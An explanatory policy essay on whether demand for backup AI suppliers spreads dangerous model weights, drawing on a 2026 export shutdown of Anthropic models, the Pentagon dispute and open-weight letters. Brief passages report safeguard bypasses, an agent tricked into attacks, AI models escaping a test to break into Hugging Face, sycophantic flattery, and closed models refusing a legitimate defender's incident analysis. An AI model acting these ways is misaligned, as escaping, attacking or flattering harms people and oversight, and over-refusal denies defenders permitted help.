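# Would demand for AI supply resilience spread dangerous model weights?

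## How a demand for backup AI could spread model weights

Many governments and firms do some of their work with AI models that a few companies develop and run in their own data centres. Such a company can go bankrupt, drop a product or come under a government order. In June 2026, for example, a US export directive led Anthropic to switch off its Fable and Mythos models for every customer. Users who have planned for such a loss keep a backup, which may be only an account with a second company. But if the backup is a copy of a capable model's weights, it gives them to someone who did not have them before, and nobody can recall copies that have spread.

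Uppsala University (2026), writing about Sweden, lists dependency and safety as two separate concerns for a country that cannot build the most advanced ("frontier") models itself. The two may be linked, because a government that ends its dependency by acquiring model weights, or by encouraging others to publish theirs, could make a dangerous capability easier to get. The risk depends a good deal on the kind of backup the government chooses.

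### Weights and who controls them

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in those operations. They come from training, in which a developer runs the model on enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The result is a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that adapting a finished model typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one. Because training is the expensive part, anyone who obtains a copy of the files gets most of what the developer paid for.

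The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, runs the model on its own computers, and sells customers access over a network. The developer can log requests, filter dangerous ones, close an abuser's account, change the model quickly or shut it down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites as an example OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

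An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" for most of them because the releases leave out the training data and training software. There are many degrees of access, and a developer might, for instance, give weights only to vetted researchers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the important dividing line at the point where the public can download the weights, after which the developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down.

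The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward, because people who have downloaded the files keep their copies even if a website takes the originals down. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but as Tse and colleagues point out, it helps only users who choose to install it.

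Release also weakens the safeguards inside the model. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a user who holds the weights can remove such safeguards much more easily than a customer of a closed service, either by fine-tuning the model (training it briefly on new examples) or by deleting the code that blocks harmful uses.

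A locally hosted model runs on computers that the user or the user's state controls, and it may be open or closed. Google Cloud, for example, sells its closed Gemini models on machines in the customer's own building, either connected to outside networks or "air-gapped" (cut off from them). The developer cannot monitor requests to an air-gapped model as they arrive or update it over the network. It also cannot switch the model off remotely, which is much of the appeal for customers.

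Model weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more specialised AI chips. A ministry that stores the weights but buys no chips therefore has no working backup. Criminals need the same hardware, which is why Tse and colleagues think that well-resourced actors pose most of the misuse risk from the largest open models.

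### Resilience, concentration and proliferation

Supply resilience is the ability to keep working when an AI supplier fails, withdraws or is ordered to stop. One way to get it is second sourcing, which means arranging at least two independent suppliers of the same or an equivalent product. A fallback model is the one a user switches to when the main model is unavailable.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something close to a second-sourcing rule for AI. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and to add an open-weight fallback. They recommend storing the fallback's weights locally and having enough computing capacity to run it, because a hosting company can close its service as easily as the original developer can. For security-critical work, they also recommend regularly testing the switch to a backup. An opinion article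 in The Korea Times (2026) argues that a state is harder to coerce by cutting off one model if it can easily move to others.

Concentration risk is the harm that can follow when many users depend on very few suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) defines it as enough dependence on critical technology providers that their unavailability or failure could do damage. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which monitors the world's financial system, applies the concern to generative AI and its few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models. Its proposed indicators include how easily a bank could replace each supplier. In the debate over AI, the term is broader than in financial regulation and includes the power that dependence gives to suppliers and to the governments that can give them orders.

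Proliferation is the spread of a hazardous capability to more holders, some of whom may misuse it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, warns that once such capabilities proliferate, "containment becomes infeasible." Proliferation depends on the capability that spreads rather than the number of files, so a thousand copies of a weak model may not count.

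A policy against concentration tends to increase the number of independent holders, which a policy against proliferation tends to reduce. The two policies conflict only when a backup involves model weights, and many backups don't involve them.

### How many new holders each backup creates

The table orders the usual arrangements by how many new parties end up holding weights, fewest first.

| Backup arrangement | New holders of weights | Control the developer keeps |
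|---|---|---|
| Two closed services | None | Full: each developer monitors, updates and withdraws its own model |
| Contractual access guarantee | None | Monitoring and updates; withdrawal only on the agreed terms |
| Weights in escrow | One custodian, and the customer if an agreed event occurs | Full until the handover, little afterwards |
| Closed model on the customer's premises | One per customer, perhaps without a readable copy | Depends on the contract and the network connection |
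| Downloaded open-weight model | One per download; potentially anyone, if the demand prompted the release | None over existing copies |
| Newly trained national model | A new developer; potentially anyone, if it publishes | None for the old suppliers; the new developer decides |

Using two closed services doesn't require moving any weights. Neither does an access guarantee, or assured access, which is a standing promise that a user will keep access to a model it does not hold. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate such promises, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies for a breach. Escrow does require moving weights, because a third party keeps a copy and hands it over if, for example, the supplier goes out of business.

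It is hard to say whether putting a closed model on a customer's premises counts as spreading its weights, because the weights are physically in the building but the customer may be unable to read them. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers to two protections. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while the processor works on it. Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party which software it is running, so that party can withhold the decryption keys if someone has altered the machine. If either protection fails, the customer can read the weights, and so may anyone who breaks into the building or bribes its staff.

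Much of what suppliers sell as "sovereign AI" sits near this part of the ranking or above it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) sorts the large American cloud companies' products by who operates the machines: the company itself, with extra technical controls for the customer; a local partner using the company's technology; or security-cleared local staff at a disconnected site. It reports that OpenAI sells governments localised access to its models, not ownership. A buyer can therefore spend heavily on sovereignty without holding model weights in any useful sense.

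The open-weight row covers two cases. In the first, a ministry downloads a model that is already on the internet. It becomes one more holder among many, and nobody else gains access. In the second, a developer publishes a model because ministries were asking for one, and everyone with the means to download the model becomes a potential holder. Only the second case is added spread, the spread of weights that resilience demand causes beyond what would have happened without it.

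A newly trained national model comes last because it can create a developer as well as a copy. Many national models are not newly trained, however. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that most countries adapt an existing open-weight model to local data, at a fraction of the cost of training a competitive one. Such projects belong with the downloads here.

The table is not ordered by danger. One stolen copy of a frontier model could be more dangerous than a million downloads of a small model for translating official forms.

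### The chain from continuity to misuse

For a wish for backups to end in harm through the spread of weights, four things have to happen:

1. Buyers want continuity of supply.
2. They choose an arrangement that creates new holders of weights.
3. The weights carry a hazard that is not already available.
4. The weights reach someone who misuses them.

Each step from demand to proliferation can fail. Buyers may want continuity but decline to pay for it, or they may pay but settle for a second closed service or a treaty. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, expects countries to combine assured access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails, and the domestic part may use modified open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the choice also depends on the available alternatives. Where governments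 severely restrict access and provide no governed alternative, users are likely to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation. If that is right, a policy meant to prevent proliferation could make these steps more likely.

The link about hazard depends on what NTIA calls marginal risk. The agency counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it passes three tests: it must be greater than the risk from comparable closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and come from future releases, beyond the risk from models people can already download. A fallback model that provides only information found in library books fails the second test, and one that merely equals last year's open models fails the third. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. It also concedes that most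 research examines models that are already out, so proof of a new hazard may arrive only after the model has been released.

Misuse requires someone with the motive, skill and hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but expresses concern about the highly motivated few. It also mentions that an attacker may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The harm would then come through a service whose weights never left the developer.

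The probability that a single purchase leads to harm is the product of the probabilities of the four links, each given that the earlier ones hold. If each link had even odds, that probability would be one in sixteen. A critic of the worry therefore needs to refute only one link. But there are many purchases, and a single bad outcome may be enough, because released weights cannot be recalled.

### Three routes to a misuser

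Demand for backup AI could spread weights most widely by encouraging new open releases. A developer that sees banks and ministries looking for a model nobody can switch off has a commercial reason to publish one, and a government may subsidise the work. Once the weights are published, malicious users can get them as soon as the banks and ministries can. But if the developer would have published anyway, to win users or embarrass a rival, then the demand for backup AI didn't add to the spread.

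Weights held privately by an escrow agent or in a customer's data centre can leak through a thief, a careless administrator or a disloyal employee. The risk grows with the number of copies, even when each holder is careful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that fifty organisations each hold a copy and that each has a one per cent chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy escapes that year is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 per cent. Good security can make that chance very small, and encryption can make a stolen file useless to the thief. A leak may also add only one holder, because an intelligence service that steals a model has no obvious reason to post it online. However, that holder may be the one the developer most wanted to exclude.

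The remaining route is through new developers. A state that trains its own model to ensure continuity acquires a computing cluster and staff who know how to train the next model. It may later publish its models or sell them on terms that current suppliers would refuse. Open weights can help such a programme start because, as NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* explains, other developers can study a model to learn about its architecture and training techniques. Capability can spread this way without any weights leaking. But a new developer matters only if it becomes capable enough, and Woodward and Rogoyski think that states starting with little or no capability cannot train models at the frontier. They think a determined state can always build last year's model, but by then that model's hazards may be available to anyone who wants them.

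## Why governments and firms want backup AI suppliers

Two disputes in 2026, both over Anthropic's models, showed buyers how they could lose an AI supplier. First, the Pentagon began to worry that Anthropic's limits on military use could make a model fail during an operation. Then, in June, the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. Banks already had to plan for the loss of any important technology supplier. Few of the resulting rules require buyers to hold model weights, but some give them a reason to.

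### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that find and fix security flaws. On 12 June, the company received an order from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department and, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

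The order took effect immediately. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

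Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos. These partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with an extra filter against the technique that had alarmed officials. Foreign companies that relied on Fable had gone without it for nineteen days. Foreign organisations that had used Mythos waited longer, because Anthropic was still working with the government on their access when Fable came back.

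In May, a customer who checked the law would have had good reason to think that export controls did not cover hosted models. As Mayer Brown points out, the Commerce Department had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as not being an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The June letter was based on the assumption that the department already had this power. One American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

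### Disputed causes

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter, and accounts of what prompted it differ. Anthropic says the letter was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the technique gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

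Other explanations have less public evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, reports two other theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over military use. That quarrel can't easily explain everything that happened that month, because the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

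The cause affects how often customers should expect a cut-off. Hoefer describes two grounds on which a government might control a model. It could act only when the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, which resembles NTIA's test of marginal risk. Or it could act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Controls on the first ground would be fairly rare, but the second could cover nearly every frontier model. Officials using the second would not have to know what every other model in the world can do, so Hoefer thinks it is easier to administer and that agencies may drift towards it. The government has published no standard that would let a customer tell which ground it was using.

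### Reactions abroad

Foreign politicians treated the shutdown as a problem of dependence. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note that described the cut-off as a step towards making such interruptions normal.

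The loss also raised a security concern. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, because defenders without them may face attackers who have them. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that an early version of Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of testing. A foreign bank or power company that lost such a tool would have to use a weaker one to look for flaws in its own software.

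The remedies that politicians proposed would affect the number of people holding weights quite differently. President Macron wanted continued access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June about supplying advanced models through trusted partners, which could be done without moving any weights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore, and others called for European models. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, asked for faster investment in research and computing in its statement *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). Such plans could eventually produce new developers holding their own weights. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology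 regulation at Oxford, preferred smaller and more efficient models to a race with the American companies.

Companies that sell or publish alternative models took advantage of the directive. The day after it was issued, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own product as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the directive. But training a large model takes much longer than a day or two, so the directive can have affected little more than the timing and advertising of the first two releases. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, publicly advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

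CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, says open models are attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use. This is true of copies that users already have, but not of future versions. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' next models, just as the United States restricted Fable. Froman says other countries must choose between models they might lose at any time and domestic or open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind and carry their own risks. Allies may pay for the second option anyway, much as Europe built the Galileo satellites despite having access to American GPS.

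### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). After months of negotiations failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

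The designations led to two court cases with opposite results. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed one on 9 March in the federal appeals court in Washington, where challenges under one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly. Anthropic brought the other before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Lin blocked the government-wide ban in late March, but the Washington court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation before it. The split meant that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for anything else, MeriTalk explains.

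On 27 August Lin struck down the designation in the case before her and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She noted that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with the company after calling it a risk, which hardly fits a real fear of sabotage. But on 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

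On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would give the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, even without evidence of bad intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

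The dispute showed two reasons a buyer might want a backup supplier. The Pentagon feared that a supplier's restrictions would stop a system it relied on. Its contractors learned that the Pentagon could forbid them to use a supplier whose product still worked. A contractor can protect itself by keeping an account with a second company, since the Pentagon is unlikely to ban both at once. The Pentagon's problem is harder to solve, because a second company may also have restrictions.

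The Pentagon looked for more AI suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's June 2026 fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. This second sourcing may also place model weights on machines that the government guards, although the developer or a cloud company can still operate those machines.

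### NSPM-11 and control of fielded systems

On 5 June, a week before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national-security work to adapt commercial or open-source AI from diverse suppliers, large and small. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. These provisions call for agencies to have a second AI service, and they allow but do not require the use of open-weight models.

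The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits. They may grant exceptions for up to a year.

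On a strict reading, this clause favours custody of the weights. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model it hosts and make it pay for a breach, but the company can still switch it off. It loses that ability only if the model runs on machines it cannot access.

The memorandum does not insist on this, however. Agencies may satisfy the clause "through contractual clauses or other means", so a promise from the supplier can be enough. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the clause as a contract term whose penalty is losing the contract. Between a promise and full custody, there are other options. For instance, a cloud company with security-cleared staff could run the model on a classified network where the developer could not access it. The cloud company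 would then also hold the weights, but the agency would not need a copy it could read or modify.

Custody of the weights would also have resolved only part of the dispute with Anthropic. A model's trained refusals are in its weights, so a government's copy would include them. To remove them, the government would need permission to retrain the model and people who know how. The supplier's legal limits on use could also still apply after the handover. Agencies that most want to avoid refusals may therefore prefer an open-weight model, which they can alter without permission, to a sealed copy of a better closed model.

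NSPM-11 may do little to spread weights, because the likely backups are guarded copies and models that are already public. The memorandum is meant to increase government control, but it also orders agencies to help American companies protect their most advanced models, including against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on their outputs. Its contract-termination rule may also reduce the diversity of supply. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside Nguyen, asks how the country gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

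### What regulators and public buyers ask for

Suppliers can also fail without a political dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading AI companies commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings, though they think another company would probably buy a failing one. Data centres are vulnerable to physical attack, too. The Next Web reports that Iranian drone strikes in 2026 cut power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

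Financial regulators have planned for supplier failure longer than most. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025, and its definition of a technology service is broad enough to include a hosted AI model. When such a service supports a critical or important function, Article 28 requires the firm to have an exit strategy. The firm must identify alternatives and write, test and review a plan for moving the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. Article 29 requires the firm to consider, before signing, whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different providers.

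DORA does not require a second contract or a local copy. A bank that uses one closed model to detect fraud could name another closed service as its replacement. It could also plan to run an open-weight model itself, which would satisfy the law's "in-house" wording. The law mentions a strategy of using several vendors, but only as an option.

An order like the one of 12 June exposes a weakness in this approach. DORA requires contracts for important services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. But no contract lets a supplier ignore an export-control order, and Anthropic had to comply the same evening. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that existing continuity frameworks had not addressed a withdrawal that the law requires and the supplier cannot fix. A bank preparing for one needs a replacement that already works, and it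 may want one beyond the reach of the same government. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines is beyond that reach, and a European closed service might be too.

Britain's critical third parties regime, whose rules took effect in January 2025, places its duties on the supplier. The Treasury can designate a company if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then test whether it can keep important services going through severe disruption, report incidents to the regulators and prepare for the end of its services. The regime does not require banks to buy from a second supplier, or anyone to provide a copy of model weights. The Bank of England's supervisors also expect banks to have exit plans for their most important outsourcing, including for a sudden exit after a supplier fails. As under DORA, the replacement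 can be another company or the bank itself.

European governments are also considering where they buy. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package. One of its proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, while the rest would stay open to all suppliers. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". The package would regulate who provides the computing, so it does not call for a second AI service or a local copy of a model. It might still make local copies more common, because a European cloud company needs a model's weights to run it, and open weights are the easiest to get.

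| Rule or proposal | Second service? | Local copy of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 (US national-security agencies) | Yes, through multiple vendors | Not required; one way to meet the clause on disabling systems |
| DORA (EU financial firms) | Not required; the exit plan may name one | Not required; the plan may bring the service in-house |
| UK critical third parties regime (designated suppliers) | No | No |
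| EU Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | No | No |

### Dependence as the motive

None of these measures requires buyers to consider whether their backup would make a dangerous capability easier for someone else to get. Stanford FSI's memo, which draws on joint research with the Carnegie Endowment, suggests why the question seldom comes up. In many middle powers and emerging economies, debates about AI sovereignty focus on dependence, market concentration and subordination to stronger states. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape control have not been central, because participants tend to see them as remote or less urgent than economic and political problems.

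The response to the Fable shutdown fits this description well. The US government said it acted out of concern about a dangerous capability, but according to the memo, foreign governments mainly saw Washington using a "kill switch". Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting AI safety ahead of building competitive models. However, the memo draws on expert discussion and research, not a survey of governments, and the workshop behind it took place only five days after the shutdown, when attention was on the loss of access. Stanford FSI also expects that priorities could change if widely available models caused serious harm across borders.

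A buyer can spread hazardous weights without considering the hazard, so we can't predict the harm from the buyer's motive alone. The harm also depends largely on which model the buyer needs. The memo distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that require the frontier, and finds that many governments have not worked out which of their uses fall into each group. A tax office that wants to keep translating letters during a cut-off can keep a small open model that is already public. A cyber-defence agency that wants to replace Mythos needs a model that can find flaws in software, and an attacker could use the same weights to find flaws to exploit.

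## The case for holding model weights locally

A user with a model's weights and the computers to run them can keep using the model without anyone's permission. In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, built this point into a detailed plan for countries that depend on foreign AI. Technology companies had made a related argument in July, in letters opposing a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Most of the companies had products to sell, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski declare no outside funding or conflict of interest.

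### Two suppliers and a stored copy

Woodward and Rogoyski propose having two independent suppliers and a stored open-weight model as a fallback. The suppliers would preferably be in different "producer states", which in practice means one in the United States and one in China. Two American suppliers protect a customer if one goes bankrupt, but a single export order could cover both. Buying the same model through two cloud companies gives even less protection. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access along with everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic itself.

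Many Western ministries would hesitate to send confidential requests to a service in China, but they might accept a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines, since the requests would stay in the building.

A government may restrict open models too, so users have to store the weights before an emergency. When Woodward and Rogoyski were writing, US officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Under such restrictions, a country that relied on American closed models and planned to download a Chinese one in an emergency might have found that the US government controlled access to both. Woodward and Rogoyski advise planners to assume that any open model could become unavailable, and to keep lawfully obtained copies.

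The plan also requires domestic computers to run models for sensitive government work and essential infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski expect these to cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training frontier models would cost billions. The computers could run an open-weight model or a closed one under licence. If a foreign supplier then withdrew, the country would still have AI, though it would be worse.

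Less capable AI may be enough for much security work. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples are sorting through logs, writing rules to detect intruders, deciding which flaws to patch first and reviewing code.

Woodward and Rogoyski also answer two arguments for doing nothing. The first is that export controls on models will fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They think this may well be true, but a country could be locked out for months or years before the controls failed, and would suffer in the meantime. The second is that the June shutdown was an aberration. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, though Woodward and Rogoyski admit they are generalising from a single case.

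### Defenders who cannot use the best tools

Attackers may keep their tools when a government cuts off a country's users. They can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model or misuse a closed one through an ordinary account. A Chinese state-sponsored group did the second in 2025, when it got Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations by pretending that the work was defensive testing.

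Defenders can lose access to closed models even without a government order. This happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first asked commercial closed models to analyze the attacker's commands. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the login credentials it referenced, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable local model and have it ready before an attack.

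Supporters of open models have emphasized this case. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and argues that safeguards on closed models can create a security problem. It adds that a local model keeps working when the cloud or the connection to it goes down.

The incident is good evidence that a local model can be useful in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about losing a supplier, because the closed services were running normally but refused a particular job. Their developers could fix that by relaxing the filters for vetted defenders. Hugging Face says the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI models that had escaped from a test carried out the attack, so it did not depend on open weights. Because GLM-5.2 was already public, Hugging Face's use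 of it gave nobody else a new capability.

### The July 2026 letters

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July led some US officials to consider barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, a new group representing startups, wrote to the commerce secretary and the White House science adviser on 22 July to oppose a ban. It wrote on behalf of 179 founders and companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The association wanted safeguards based on a model's capabilities, users and deployment, with no general restriction on publishing weights. It also argued that an American ban would not stop the models spreading in other markets, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*.

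Woodward and Rogoyski also note that the association's letter accepted that government and critical-infrastructure systems might need stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary controls or operates remotely. The association did not want those rules to cover public weights that an American company hosts itself, unless the foreign developer kept some control or access. They note, too, that the letter acknowledged that most users would reach the largest open models through specialised cloud companies, which can check customers' identities, log requests and limit use. These users can move to another host if one fails, but an order to all the hosts would still cut them off, so they lack the independence that Woodward and Rogoyski want.

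A second letter followed on 24 July, with 25 signatories and a wider purpose. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories asked the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They made two arguments about security:

- Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect attacks, simulate them and respond.
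- Closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and reliance on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. A release that gives defenders a better model also gives it to attackers, so the first argument works only if defenders gain more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement for Anthropic that it was at least as likely that attackers would gain more. But he agreed that open weights give customers greater control, which is the letter's most relevant point for supply resilience.

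Market figures give the second argument some support. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88 per cent of the requests that large American companies' software sends to language models. Kostanyan, who works for the open-weight developer Reflection, compares this to planting a single variety of corn, which one disease can wipe out. The comparison also applies to backups, because if every bank stored the same open model, their fallbacks would all have the same flaws.

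### Who signed and what they sell

The first 25 signatories of the 24 July letter included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, security companies and venture funds (James, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an updated copy of the letter, lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, but not Anthropic.

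| Company | Signed the 24 July letter? | Main AI business |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At first publication | Chips that train and run models |
| Microsoft | At first publication | Cloud computing and software |
| Mistral | At first publication | Open-weight models and related services |
| Replit | At first publication | A software-building service that uses other companies' models |
| Google, OpenAI | Within days | Mostly closed models |
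| Amazon | By 3 August | Cloud computing |
| Anthropic | No | Closed models |

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that principle explains much of this support. More open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on them. Replit gets cheaper models that it can customise. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have been worried about the government deciding which models a company can offer. OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret in any case, because Woodward and Rogoyski report that two leading closed-model developers were arguing the opposite case in Washington that same week. Their source identifies the two as OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

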